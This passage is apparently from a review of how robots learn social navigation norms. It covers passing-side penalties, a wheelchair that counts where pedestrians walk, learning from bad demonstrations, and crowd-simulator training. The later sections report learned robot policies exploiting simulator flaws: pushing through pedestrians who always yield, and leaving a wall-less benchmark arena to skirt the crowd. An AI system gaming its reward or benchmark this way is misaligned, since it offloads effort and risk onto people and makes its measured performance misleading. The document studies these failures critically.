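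The game overstates the robot's difficulty. Real walkers have a second or two to see which way the robot is drifting and adjust, so a robot that kept left among people who keep right would probably cause more hesitation than collisions.

### A small penalty for the wrong side

Chen and colleagues kept the self-play and added a small penalty for configurations that break the chosen rule. To produce right-handed behavior, they penalized an agent in three situations:

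- Passing: somebody is coming toward it, one to four meters ahead and up to two meters to its right.
- Overtaking: a slower agent is going roughly the same way, up to three meters ahead and up to a meter to its left.
- Crossing: somebody less than two meters away is crossing from its left to its right, with a further condition on how the two are moving relative to each other.

If both agents keep right, each has the other on its left, so neither incurs the passing penalty. Reversing left and right in the three definitions produces left-handed behavior. Chen and colleagues trained a right-handed policy and a left-handed policy from the same starting network, and each learned to keep to its intended side.

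With these regions, training settled on the desired behavior within 700 episodes, or rounds of practice, compared with 1,250 when the regions were 30% smaller. Larger regions could make training unstable. As long as training settled, the size of the regions made little difference to the final policy, because good behavior lies outside them.

The researchers then tested the policies in 200 random encounters. The figures below give the share of right-handed behavior for two agents. Right-handed overtaking means passing on the left.

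| Policy | Passing | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA, the hand-written avoidance rule | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| Self-play without a penalty | 90% | 68% | 37% |
| Self-play with the right-handed penalty | 98% | 85% | 83% |
| Self-play with the left-handed penalty | 2% | 15% | 14% |

Following a rule increased delay by about 20%, from only about a quarter of a second. With four agents, the share of encounters in which the right-handed policy followed each rule fell to 88%, 71% and 70%. An encounter counted as breaking a rule if the agent spent more than half a second in that rule's penalty region. Because training used the same regions, the test shows that the agents learned to avoid what the researchers had penalized. It doesn't show whether pedestrians would draw the regions in the same places.

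In the two-by-two game, a penalty might lower the payoff for both moving left from 1 to 0.9. Both moving left is still an equilibrium, since a walker who switches alone gets 0. The share of right moves above which learning favors the right falls only from 50% to about 47%, so a policy that started out moving right 40% of the time would still end up on the left. In the much richer simulation, agents trained with the penalty could also still pass on the wrong side after 2,000 episodes, because their random actions rarely led them to pass on the other side. Chen and colleagues addressed this by mirroring some of the simulated trajectories during training, so that the network learned from both kinds of passing.

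They tested the right-handed policy on a robotic vehicle that drove at walking speed through a busy indoor space on campus, among students and tourists. It drove to ten randomly chosen destinations, on average more than 50 meters apart. About ten people a minute came within two meters of it, and the safety driver walking behind never had to step in. At that speed, the ten runs amount to at least seven minutes of driving and about 70 close encounters. This is decent evidence that the vehicle could get through a crowd. But the researchers did not run the left-handed policy or the one without a penalty in the same halls, and they report no ratings from the people the vehicle passed, so it's hard to tell from this test how much the passing rule contributed.

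### Saying what not to do

Chen and colleagues argue that it is hard to specify exactly how people walk but easy to specify what counts as a violation. Their results support this for passing sides. They never had to specify when an agent should start to turn or by how much, because the agents learned this from the rewards for speed and safety. The penalty only had to make the agents favor one of the nearly equally good solutions, so its boundaries could be rough.

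But a designer can write down a violation only if she already knows the rule. Chen and colleagues knew that people in North America keep right, so they built that rule into the penalties, and their robot learned only how to follow it. In a country where people keep left, somebody would have to notice and swap the penalties. Their list of violations also did not cover groups of people walking together, which they leave to future work, although driving through the middle of a family surely breaks a norm.

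Adding a region for every rule is also harder than adding the first three. Everett and colleagues report that the earlier penalties worked reliably, but warn that designing such rewards "quickly becomes a difficult problem in itself." Balancing several objectives can leave a policy stuck in behavior that nobody wanted, because every small change scores worse. Their later system mainly rewards arriving and penalizes collisions and near-collisions.

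An agent trained with a penalty will still break the rule whenever that saves enough time, just as people walk on the wrong side of a corridor when it is enough of a shortcut. If the penalty for walking between people who are talking were small, the robot would go around them only when the detour was short.

Finally, being considerate sometimes requires action. *Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that Woven by Toyota built for apartment buildings near Mount Fuji. The researchers programmed its considerate maneuver by hand. The robot drives down the middle of the hallway until it detects somebody eight meters ahead, then moves to the left, the customary side in Japan. The route planner does this by adding a penalty to every step, from 0 for going along the left-hand lane to 1 for going against it, as long as somebody is in range.

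In a pilot study with ten people, the robot either stopped, drove along one side the whole time, or moved aside as a person approached. Participants generally rated stopping lowest. Some felt uneasy about the robot that was already on one side, because they couldn't tell whether it would suddenly change position. That robot and the one that moved aside might well both avoid every violation on a list, but participants preferred the one that moved aside. Even so, moving aside at six meters felt uncomfortably close, and doing so at ten meters confused some of them.

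The main study had 42 participants, all company employees who had lived in Japan for at least a year. In a straight hallway, they rated a robot that moved aside as safer and smoother than one that stopped, slowed down or drove on steadily. They also found it more polite than one that slowed down or drove on, but not significantly more polite than one that stopped. At a blind corner, no behavior did clearly better. Some participants wanted a sign that the robot had noticed them, while others preferred it to do nothing special.

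In the straight hallway, all four versions of the robot kept left, so the study did not test whether the choice of side mattered. The robot that moved aside also drove 20 centimeters closer to the wall than the others, which may account for part of its advantage. Even so, the interviews suggest that people valued the early movement as a sign that the robot had recognized them. A penalty region a few meters long seems unlikely to produce such a sign, because an agent can stay out of the region without signaling anything.

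### Letting a few observations decide

If nobody tells the robot which side to use, it could be trained to avoid arbitrary choices. Hu and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Matching on any of the first nine levers scores 1 point, and matching on the tenth scores 0.9. Two strangers who each pick one of the nine at random will match one time in nine, but if both pull the tenth, they score 0.9 every time. Hu and colleagues' method trains agents to find such solutions. Treutlein and colleagues report that agents trained this way did better with human partners in the card game Hanabi than agents trained by ordinary self-play.

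In a corridor, neither side stands out in this way. The nearest thing to the tenth lever is probably to slow down or stop and let the other person choose, which the Woven pilot participants liked least. (An online survey that Shiba and colleagues cite found stopping the most polite option, so opinion on this is not settled.)

Lerer and Peysakhovich instead let the robot see a little of what the group already does. They tested the idea on a grid where ten simulated drivers earned 1 point for each destination reached and lost 5 for hitting another driver. In 20 separate training runs, the drivers settled on driving either on the left or on the right. A driver trained in one kind of group did badly in the other. The researchers then trained a new driver in self-play, but also rewarded it for choosing the same actions that drivers in the target group had chosen in a few observed situations. Twenty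 observations, two for each driver, were enough to steer it to the target group's convention. Copying those 20 actions without self-play did not produce a competent driver.

So few examples are enough because self-play teaches the agents to drive, and the observations only have to pick out one of two equilibria. There were more options in another of their experiments, where a speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks to go to, using any of 20 symbols. That allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 different languages, and a listener trained only by copying did badly. In a hunting game, observations led agents to a cooperative convention that self-play alone never found. It earned them higher rewards than the convention they reached on their own.

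The observations in these experiments came from simulated agents that had already settled on a convention, so they showed hardly any disagreement. The method relies on this agreement, because Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that the group is playing some equilibrium. Pedestrians are less consistent. If 90% of people in a building keep right, then 20 independently observed passes will almost never show a majority on the left. If only 60% do, a majority will be on the left about one time in eight, and the count will be tied about as often.

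Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, tried a related method with recordings of real drivers. Their simulated cars earned 1 point for reaching a destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. With this reward alone, a car may learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, so they trained a separate policy to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, then trained the cars in self-play with a penalty for straying too far from that policy. When tested among replayed recordings of human traffic, the cars caused a collision in 0.7% of scenarios, compared with 2.1% for cars trained by self-play alone. The rate was 12.5% for a policy trained by imitation on the same 30 minutes, and still 1.6% for one trained by imitation on 52 days of driving.

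The half hour of recordings also changed behavior for which nobody had written a penalty. The cars kept longer distances, yielded at intersections and took an average of 64 steps per trip, compared with 38 under pure self-play. This is an advantage over Chen and colleagues' method, in which each norm needs its own region. But the replayed drivers did not react to the simulated car, so the results don't show how people would respond to it. In the 200 most difficult scenarios, the rate of collisions that the cars caused rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. The anchor policy also learns whatever the recorded drivers do, whether it is a rule they would defend or just a habit.

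## A wheelchair that counts where people walk and treats the habit as a rule

Johnson and Kuipers's wheelchair, Vulcan, learns rules mostly by counting. It records where pedestrians walk. By their account, if pedestrians favor one side, Vulcan treats that bias as a social norm and follows it. The method needs no theory of what pedestrians want and no simulated pedestrians.

### Counting in bins

Vulcan's original planner looked five seconds ahead for a trajectory that made good progress with little risk of collision. It did not favor either side of a corridor. To make it favor one, Johnson and Kuipers described buildings with a topological map, which divides a building into paths, such as corridors, and places, such as the intersections where corridors meet. A gateway is the line people cross between neighboring areas. On this map, a person can only travel along a path or cross a gateway.

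Vulcan expresses a pedestrian's position across the corridor as a number from 0, touching the left-hand wall, to 1, touching the right-hand wall, as seen in the direction of travel. It divides this range into equal bins. Each time its lasers detect a pedestrian, the program adds one to the count for the matching bin. Dividing each count by the total gives the probability that people walk in that part of the corridor. The program keeps separate counts for gateways.

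People also choose where to walk based on who is coming. If a corridor has ten bins and three people nearby could each be in any bin, walking either way, there are 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 possible situations, and a robot would never see most of them. Johnson and Kuipers therefore split the corridor into a few wide lanes and record only whether each lane is empty and, if it isn't, which way the nearest person in it is walking. Two lanes give nine situations, few enough for the robot to collect observations of each.

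These counts record people's positions across the width of a corridor but not the corridor's location, so they apply to any building that has corridors. A record tied to one floor plan would be useless in another building. Johnson and Kuipers suggest that a robot that stays in one building could start from the general counts and refine them there.

The abstraction also discards the reasons people walked where they did. If notice boards drew people to the right-hand wall of the training corridors, Vulcan would stay close to that wall even in buildings without them. Johnson and Kuipers report no separate test in a building new to the wheelchair, so the claim that the rule carries over rests mainly on the design of the map.

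The planner turns the probabilities into costs. According to the paper's text, the cost of a position is proportional to the probability of people not being there, so a bin with a probability of 0.5 has a lower cost than one with 0.1. But the printed equation divides a constant by one minus the probability, which gives the popular bin a higher cost (2, if the constant is 1) than the unpopular one (about 1.1). A wheelchair using this equation would avoid the places where people walk. Vulcan did the opposite, so the equation is presumably a misprint.

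### Ninety minutes with each planner

Johnson and Kuipers collected the counts while Vulcan explored campus buildings with its original planner. They then had it drive a figure-eight loop of corridors for about 90 minutes with each planner, at varying times of day. The passers-by it met did not know about the experiment.

| | Original planner | Planner with the learned norm |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair's mean position in corridors | 0.48 | 0.66 |
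| Wheelchair's mean position at gateways | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Pedestrians' mean position in corridors | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Pedestrians' mean position at gateways | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Oncoming pedestrians passed | 42 | 61 |
| Share who passed on the wheelchair's left | 59.5% | 88.5% |
| Mean passing distance | 0.50 m | 0.52 m |

When the wheelchair and a pedestrian both keep right, they pass on each other's left, so the wheelchair clearly followed the local rule more often. The passing distance hardly changed because the learned norm affects only which route counts as good progress. The planner still weighs progress against collision risk as before.

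Vulcan also drove further right than the people it met, probably because its planner favors the positions people use most instead of reproducing the spread of the counts. If 60% of people walk right of center and 40% left of it, the planner will go right whenever nothing is in the way, which turns a mild tendency among pedestrians into something close to a fixed rule for the robot.

### Why the pedestrians moved too

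Pedestrians moved right by 7 percent of the corridor's width, or 15 to 20 centimeters. Johnson and Kuipers conjecture that people can more easily predict a wheelchair that keeps to one side, and that this makes them more likely to follow the same norm. They take the result as an example of norms reinforcing themselves.

A simpler explanation is that people avoid wheelchairs. When Vulcan keeps to its right, an oncoming pedestrian sees a large machine on her left and moves right to avoid it. Johnson and Kuipers could have tested this by reversing Vulcan's learned preference so that it kept left. If pedestrians had then moved left by a similar amount, the shift would have had little to do with the norm of keeping right.

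Vulcan may also have met different crowds in the two sets of runs. Johnson and Kuipers do not say that they assigned the planners to times of day at random, and Vulcan passed 61 oncoming people with one planner and 42 with the other, so the corridors may have been busier in one set. But if one crowd had been generally keener on keeping right, its members should have moved right at gateways too, and the difference there was negligible.

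The result is less certain than the reported significance (p < .001) suggests. Judging from the test statistic and the spread of positions, the comparison seems to use about a thousand position readings for each planner. Vulcan cannot have met nearly that many people, so many of these must be repeated readings of the same person walking down the same corridor, which are not independent. The shift may well be real, but the experiment doesn't show what caused it.

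If the wheelchair did cause it, a robot that kept counting would be counting people who were reacting to the robot. Johnson and Kuipers avoided this in the experiment because the original planner was driving when they collected the counts, but it would happen to a robot that refined its counts in one building, as they suggest. Suppose pedestrians always respond as strongly as they did here, and Vulcan always drives 0.11 further right than the people it last counted. On its second count, Vulcan would find pedestrians at 0.62 and move to 0.73. They would then move to about 0.65, Vulcan would follow, and eventually pedestrians would settle at about 0.66 and Vulcan at about 0.77. The records would show a much stronger norm than the original, and nothing in them would indicate that the robot had helped to make it.

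One wheelchair only affects the people near it. A fleet could influence which side people walk on, especially in a building without a clear habit, because either side works well once enough others use it. A later section discusses the same concern about AI systems that millions of people use.

### What most people do

Counting where people walk was enough to learn to keep right because that rule is a convention, which people follow because others do. Many other regularities in behavior are no reason for others to do the same.

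A robot could count other habits in the same hallway. Most students look at their phones as they walk, rush between classes, and cut the corner at intersections because it is shorter. Any of these habits could easily be more regular than a mean position of 0.55, and a program that counts would give it at least as much weight. But nobody thinks that other people ought to look at their phones, and nobody reproaches a student who puts hers away. Johnson and Kuipers write that a robot should not cut corners, since doing so makes collisions more likely, but that is their own judgment about safety. If pedestrians in their buildings had mostly cut corners, Vulcan would have learned to do the same from the gateway counts.

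Counting can also miss a norm that people often break. Suppose nearly everyone in a building thinks a wheelchair user should get into the elevator first, but in the morning rush only three in ten let her. A robot that learned by counting what people do would push in ahead of her.

Rules that nobody breaks are even harder to detect. In 90 minutes, probably no pedestrian walked between a parent and a toddler who were holding hands, and probably none walked down the corridor backward, so both have a count of zero. The first would make people angry and the second would only puzzle them, but the counts give both the same probability and therefore the same penalty. A robot would then do either one to save the same small distance. It can't learn the difference from angry looks either, because nobody does the thing that would provoke them.

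Arnold and Scheutz (2023), in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, use Malle and colleagues' distinction between a norm's prevalence, which is how regularly people follow it, and its demand, which is the pressure the community puts on people to comply. Vulcan measures only prevalence.

Engineers often get from habit to rule by making an assumption about their data. *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, by Guo, Wang and colleagues, assumes that the demonstrators comply with the norms, and compares the robot to a child who learns from well-behaved adults. The method learns a separate reward function for each norm, and another function that sets how much each norm matters in a given situation. A household robot, for example, should respect privacy when it enters a bathroom that may be occupied, but that norm doesn't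 apply in the kitchen. The method is useful, but it works only if somebody has chosen well-behaved demonstrators, and nobody chose the people who happened to walk past Vulcan.

### Showing a robot what not to do

A robot that sees only good behavior learns little about the situations that good behavior avoids. Lee, Choi and Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes*, therefore add demonstrations of what not to do. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, do the same with the maximum-entropy method behind the Freiburg wheelchair. They present failed demonstrations as a way to reduce ambiguity about which reward explains the behavior.

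In their version, each feature has two weights, which the program adds together. It fits one to the good demonstrations by feature matching, as the Freiburg program did. It sets the other to the robot's average for that feature minus the average in the bad demonstrations, divided by a constant. Suppose the robot averages one step next to a person per trip, the bad demonstrations average five, and the constant is 10. The second weight is then (1 − 5)/10 = −0.4, which makes closeness less attractive. If the bad trips reach the destination as often as the robot does, the second weight for that feature is zero, so the robot doesn't learn from them to avoid the destination.

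Shiarlis and colleagues first tried this on a small grid with a robot, a target and a moving obstacle. Adding failed demonstrations made the learned reward drop around the obstacle, as it did in the true reward function, instead of staying flat as if the obstacle did not matter.

The more realistic test used a telepresence robot, a screen on wheels through which a distant person can talk to people in a room. An expert drove it toward somebody 47 times, politely avoiding another person on the way. For safety, the researchers recorded 59 examples of bad behavior in a simulator, where they drove into people, followed them or stood right next to them. They had no true reward function for comparison, so they inferred one reward function from the polite drives and another from the rude ones, treated both as the truth, and generated new demonstrations from them.

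The method that learned from both polite and rude drives scored clearly better on the polite reward than the method that learned only from polite ones. All the methods scored about equally low on the rude reward. Copying polite drives was apparently enough to avoid being rude in that room, and the rude drives mostly helped the robot behave more politely. Shiarlis and colleagues did not drive a real robot with the learned policy, leaving that to future work.

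The label is the important part for the problem of habits, because marking a recording of corner-cutting as bad can outweigh any number of pedestrians who do it. But as with Chen and colleagues' penalties, somebody has to know the norm already. Here the experimenters decided that following people and standing next to them were rude. Researchers also still write such rules in directly. In *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (2026), a simulated robot loses 0.25 points for passing pedestrians on the wrong side. An example is easier to give than a formula, but it covers only violations that someone thought to demonstrate.

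*Learning Social Navigation from Positive and Negative Demonstrations and Rule-Based Specifications* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) combines labeled demonstrations with hand-written rules. Its learned reward resembles Vulcan's counts because it is high where good demonstrations are dense. Each demonstration is labeled good (+1) or bad (−1), and raises or lowers the reward of similar situations accordingly.

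In one example, a person stood still and the robot could pass on either side. When trained only on good examples, the reward favored the right side simply because more of the demonstrations had gone that way. Adding 337 bad examples, in which the robot ran into the person, lowered the reward near the person. Adding rules for reaching the goal and keeping clear of obstacles made the robot leave more room.

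The main test was a simulated elevator, with two people getting on while one got off. Over 500 trials in each of two layouts, the robot succeeded more than 99% of the time, compared with 65% to 79% for two existing methods. Without the learned reward, its success rate fell to 83% and 80%, so the demonstrations helped. Kim and colleagues did not run the elevator test without the bad examples, so only the illustration with the standing person shows what those examples added. The bad examples were collisions, which an obstacle rule can already cover. Kim and colleagues say the same method could encode broader social norms by treating undesired behavior as bad examples. That seems right, but they did not test it.

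### Obligations in a simulated supermarket

Another approach is to write down the rules before learning the task. Scheutz and Little do this for a simulated shopper in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*. ("Deontic" means concerning obligation and permission.) The learner watches other shoppers. If it has seen only one action in a situation, it treats that action as obligatory. If it has seen several, it treats those as permitted and unseen actions as forbidden.

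The learner watched 1,000 trips to the shopping baskets in a supermarket laid out as a grid of 437 squares. It found an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 squares that offered a choice. That left little to learn, so it completed nearly every trip from the start, while an ordinary reinforcement learner needed around 1,500 rounds of practice to do well. It also broke no norms, whereas an ordinary learner on the full shopping task could commit more than 50 violations in a single early round.

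But most of those 278 obligations are to step in a particular direction from a particular square. A shopper who went around the other side of a shelf would wrong nobody. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that an action that looks obligatory may simply be the best one, and that an action that is never observed may be inefficient rather than forbidden. The demonstrators had also learned to behave well beforehand, from a penalty of 50 points for every violation.

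To find more general rules, the program then compared two full shopping trips with different shopping lists, found the places both shoppers had visited, and checked what had changed there. It inferred that a shopper must get a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. Paying is a real obligation, and the simulator flags anyone who leaves without doing it. Getting a basket is just a convenient way to shop. The simulator's norms forbid stealing carts, blocking the exit and putting food back on the wrong shelf, but they don't require anyone to take a basket. The program treated paying and getting a basket as the same kind of rule because both shoppers did both.

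Still, this method has an advantage over Vulcan's costs, because a person can read the rules. A store manager could look through the list and delete the one about baskets. When the method is wrong about an action that nobody took, it is also wrong in the cautious direction, and may forbid something harmless. But in real hallways, people push a robot into situations that no demonstrator was ever in. Every action is then forbidden, and Scheutz and Little note that their learner would not know how to get out. The method also learns bad habits. If the shoppers it watched all left their carts in the middle of the aisle, it would conclude that it must do so too.

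### The point of a rule

A robot cannot learn from a list of obligations, even a correct one, when a rule stops applying. Arnold and Scheutz call this missing knowledge the "spirit" of a norm, the part that matters most to uphold when circumstances change. In Pittsburgh, a delivery robot waiting at a crosswalk stopped in a curb cut, the ramp between sidewalk and street, and blocked a person in a wheelchair who was trying to cross. Waiting for the light is a good rule, but people who follow it also keep out of the way of someone who has no other route. Similarly, a hospital robot should answer a visitor who speaks to it, but it should not stop in the middle of a busy hallway to do so.

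Arnold and Scheutz conclude that neither rules nor data are enough alone. A designer can't list every exception in advance. Data on praise and blame show that people objected in one case and not in another, but may not show why. Arnold and Scheutz want robots to combine learning from data with common-sense reasoning about what a norm is for. They argue from cases rather than experiments, so how well this combination would work is still an open question.

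Arnold and Scheutz also discuss an objection by Coggins and Steinert, who doubt that robots should comply with norms at all, because some norms are outdated or oppressive and compliant robots could help keep them in place. Arnold and Scheutz reply that people who change norms rely on other norms to do it, and that robots among people can hardly ignore norms. The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't help a robot like Vulcan, which has no other norms to appeal to. If the people in a building habitually made visitors step aside for staff, Vulcan would learn to expect that as readily as it learned to keep right.

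Asking people is a more direct way to find out what they expect. Malle, Rosen and colleagues, in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, propose first identifying a community's norms empirically, then repeatedly checking the robot's behavior against the community's feedback. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022) describes a program that learns from written text both what is normal and what is normative. In Vulcan's hallways, a researcher could have asked passers-by whether they would mind someone walking on the left or looking at a phone, and whether they thought others would mind. A few dozen answers would probably have separated the convention from the habit, which more counting could not have done.

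## Robots that learn to push through simulated crowds

Vulcan learned from people it met in real hallways, but robots that learn by trial and error mostly practice among simulated pedestrians. This can lead to simulator exploitation, in which a robot scores well by relying on a flaw in the simulation that real people or surroundings do not share. In crowd simulators, the obvious flaw is how readily pedestrians get out of the way.

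### What a robot earns by driving straight

Several later experiments build on the simulator described in *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (2018), by Chen, Liu and colleagues in Lausanne, Switzerland. This Chen is not the one who led the MIT work on passing sides. ORCA steers the simulated people, who start on a circle with a radius of four meters and walk to the opposite side. The robot first imitates 3,000 demonstrations by ORCA, then practices for about 10,000 rounds.

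The robot is trained with the same reward the MIT team used. It receives 1 for arriving, −0.25 for a collision, which also ends the attempt, and a smaller penalty for coming within 20 centimeters of somebody. If the robot's preferred speed is one meter per second, a reward loses 10% of its value for every second of delay.

A toy calculation shows how this can teach rudeness. Suppose a robot and a simulated person, each 60 centimeters wide, meet head-on. The person wants 80 centimeters between their centers, which leaves a gap of 20 centimeters. Under ORCA, each should move 40 centimeters to the side, but the robot drives straight on. The person moves her 40 centimeters, replans, finds that 40 are still missing and takes half of those as well. She has then covered 3/4 of the distance, and after the next step 7/8. If she replans four times a second, after a second and a half she has moved almost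 79 centimeters on her own. (ORCA actually divides up changes in velocity, so the fractions are only illustrative.)

Suppose also that the trip is eight meters long, that stepping aside delays the robot by half a second, and that waiting for the person delays it by two seconds.

| What happens | Robot arrives after | Reward, discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Robot drives straight, person makes way | 8 s | 0.43 |
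| Robot does its half | 8.5 s | 0.41 |
| Robot waits for the person to pass | 10 s | 0.35 |
| Robot drives straight, person does not move | collision after 4 s | −0.16 |

Driving straight earns the most reward because the reward doesn't account for the person having to do all the avoiding. Only a collision could deter the robot, and none happens when pedestrians always make way. By the same arithmetic, driving straight beats stepping aside only if people get out of the way in more than about 96% of encounters. If one person in twenty were staring at a phone and didn't move, stepping aside would earn more.

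Real people often step aside for a machine that keeps coming, so a pushy robot might get through a lobby quite well. It would still hit the occasional person who didn't see it, and everyone else would have to do all the yielding. The usual reward penalizes the collisions but not the robot's failure to yield.

### Making the robot invisible

The standard remedy is to hide the robot from the simulated people. They still avoid each other but not the robot, so a robot that drives straight at somebody hits them. *Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2020) uses this setting to prevent an "extremely aggressive policy" in which the robot forces everybody to yield. It also deducts 20 points for a collision, twice what the robot earns for arriving.

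Researchers still give the same reason, as in *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* by Zhou, Piao and colleagues (December 2025) and *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* by Li and Garcke (August 2026).

Chen and colleagues in Lausanne had earlier used an invisible robot for a different purpose, to test whether a robot could anticipate how people move without its own behavior affecting theirs. They also tested a visible robot, which they considered more realistic. They ran each method through 500 random encounters in each setting.

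| Method steering the robot | Success when people ignore the robot | Success when people react to it |
|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 43% | 99% |
| CADRL, an earlier learned method from MIT | 78% | 94% |
| LSTM-RL, adapted from a later MIT method | 95% | 98% |
| LM-SARL, the Lausanne method | 100% | 100% |

The ORCA robot does only half of the avoiding, and when the simulated people did not do the other half, it collided in 57% of encounters. When they reacted to the robot, even the weakest method succeeded 94% of the time, because the people made up for its mistakes. In one example where people could not see the robot, CADRL passed them aggressively in the middle of the crowd. Its collision rate fell from 22% to 3% once people reacted, but it then spent 10% of its time within 20 centimeters of somebody, which is the closest these papers come to measuring pushing.

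The Lausanne robot showed no sign of this aggressiveness. It took 10.6 seconds on average among people who reacted to it and 10.5 among people who did not, whereas driving straight across the circle at one meter per second would take 8. Perhaps the ORCA demonstrations had taught it to do its share of the avoiding before it started practicing. The two times are not strictly comparable, because the researchers removed the penalty for closeness when the robot was invisible to people. Liu and colleagues dropped the demonstrations because ORCA tends to freeze in dense crowds. Neither they nor the two later papers report training a visible robot to see how aggressive it would become. Their warning is plausible, but it is based on reasoning about the simulator, not on a measured effect.

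Pérez-D'Arpino, Liu and colleagues at Stanford (2020), in *Robot Navigation in Constrained Pedestrian Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot in simulated corridors and doorways among pedestrians that could see it. The pedestrians, controlled by ORCA, made only part of the move needed to avoid a collision and left the rest to the robot, although it followed a different policy. The robot learned to slow down and even back up for people, so training among cooperative pedestrians does not always teach a robot to push through. But its collisions with pedestrians rose from 2% of runs with four people to 19% with sixteen. A conventional planner collided in only 1% of the runs with sixteen people, but ran out of time in 35%. The robot's collisions would fit the half-share problem, in which the robot does not make its part of the move, but they could also simply reflect a lack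 of space.

### What invisibility costs

Simulated people don't react to an invisible robot, so it can't discover that slowing down a little lets a person go first, or that drifting to one side early invites her to take the other. The MIT agents trained by self-play did react to each other, which is how they came to share a passing side. Liu and colleagues list this setting first among their limitations. They write that real pedestrians and robots affect each other, and that because their robot has no effect on people, its social awareness is hard to measure or build into the design.

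In the toy calculation, an invisible robot has to learn to provide the whole 80 centimeters of separation itself. When it meets a real person who provides her half, the two end up 120 centimeters apart, which is harmless in a lobby. But when two people walk side by side toward it in a narrow hallway, the robot is likely to retreat or wait, because nobody in training ever moved closer together to let it through. The conventional planners that the Freiburg wheelchair was meant to improve on behave in much the same way.

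Standing still also becomes dangerous, because a simulated person who can't see the robot may walk straight into it, and the simulator counts that as a collision like any other. Training therefore encourages the robot to keep dodging rather than stop in somebody's path. A real pedestrian would usually walk around a stopped robot, and may find it much easier to predict than one that darts about.

Making the robot invisible closes only one loophole. Li and Garcke found another in CrowdNav++, a widely used benchmark by Liu's group, where a robot must cross a 12-by-12-meter space among 20 people who don't react to it. The space had no walls, so a robot could leave it, go around the crowd and come back in to reach its destination. The robot left the space in 16% of the successful runs of the benchmark's own learned method, and in about 20% of the successful runs of the robots that Li and Garcke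 trained.

Li and Garcke then added walls and counted touching them as a collision. The benchmark's method had a reported success rate of 87.0% without walls, but reached only about 74.5% after retraining with them. Li and Garcke's own method, which plans five steps at a time, fell from 90.6% to 84.7%. A robot steered by ORCA, which learns nothing, also left the space in 32% of its successes, so the detour was not purely learned. But a learning robot has a reason to keep taking it. In a real station hall, walking around the crowd might even be considerate, but it was a flaw here because the benchmark was presented as a measure of how well a robot moves through a crowd.

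### Pedestrians with different habits

One alternative is to train the robot among several kinds of simulated people. In *Crowd-Aware Robot Navigation for Pedestrians with Multiple Collision Avoidance Strategies*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2021) steered some pedestrians with ORCA and others with the social forces model. The robot practiced in four simulated environments in parallel, two with each kind of pedestrian. For comparison, the researchers trained one policy with only ORCA pedestrians and another with only social-force pedestrians.

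Each of these policies did better than the other among the kind of pedestrians it had trained with. The policy trained on both kinds had the highest success rate in all five test settings, including one in which the robot met only other robots. Over 500 runs in each of the four settings with pedestrians, it succeeded between 93.6% and 99.6% of the time. The success of a robot steered by ORCA depended heavily on whether the pedestrians also followed ORCA. When everyone started on a circle, it succeeded in 86% of runs among ORCA pedestrians and 22% among social-force pedestrians.

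Mixing the two models keeps a robot from depending on the quirks of either, but it may not remove the incentive to push, because walkers in both models move away from whoever comes too close. The toy calculation suggests that adding a few people who don't move could help. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier system that did something similar, with some pedestrians following ORCA and others simply walking forward.

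### Measuring how people react to a robot

A more direct approach is to measure how far real people move aside for a robot. In *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking*, Agrawal, Dengler and Bennewitz (2024) extended the social forces model with a separate force that pushes pedestrians away from the robot. They fitted it to JRDB, a set of recordings made by a robot among people. They estimated the forces between pedestrians from the paths of people more than three meters from the robot, and the force from the robot from the paths of people close to it.

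When the model treated the robot as just another pedestrian, its predictions of where people near the robot would walk were off by 0.75 meters on average. With the separate force for the robot, the error fell to 0.59 meters. This is good evidence that people treat robots differently from how they treat other people. But 0.59 meters is a large error when 20 centimeters separates a polite pass from an uncomfortable one. The recordings had no obstacles, so the model covers open spaces but not corridors. The force also only pushes people away from the robot, although some people walk up to a robot out of curiosity.

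Realistic reactions alone would not stop a robot from pushing, and might even reward pushing if people keep well away from robots. Agrawal and colleagues therefore also penalize the robot for disturbing people. At every step, the simulator computes where each pedestrian would go next with and without the robot's force, and the robot loses points in proportion to the distance between the two positions. The penalty accounts for the person's effort, which the usual reward leaves out.

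They compared the robot with an otherwise identical one trained without the penalty and with two conventional planners, in five scenarios of 100 runs each. To measure the disturbance, they ran each scenario twice, with and without the robot's force on people, and compared the pedestrians' paths using the Fréchet distance. This is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other without either turning back.

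In four scenarios, the robot with the penalty disturbed people least, although the differences were significant in only two of them. When people passed each other in parallel streams, for example, the distance was 0.69, against 0.78 without the penalty. In the remaining scenario, where the robot started in the middle of a circle of people all walking toward the opposite side, the robot with the penalty did worse (4.72) than the one trained without it (4.43). Agrawal and colleagues note that the robot had not trained for this situation.

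The penalty counts every sidestep by a pedestrian as harm. When two people meet in a doorway, one has to give way, and a robot with a heavy penalty would always be the one to do it. That is probably a reasonable default for a delivery robot, but less so for someone using a robotic wheelchair. Agrawal and colleagues also tested the robot on the same model of people they had used to train it, so their results don't show how much real pedestrians would have to move.

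### Asking people which robot they prefer

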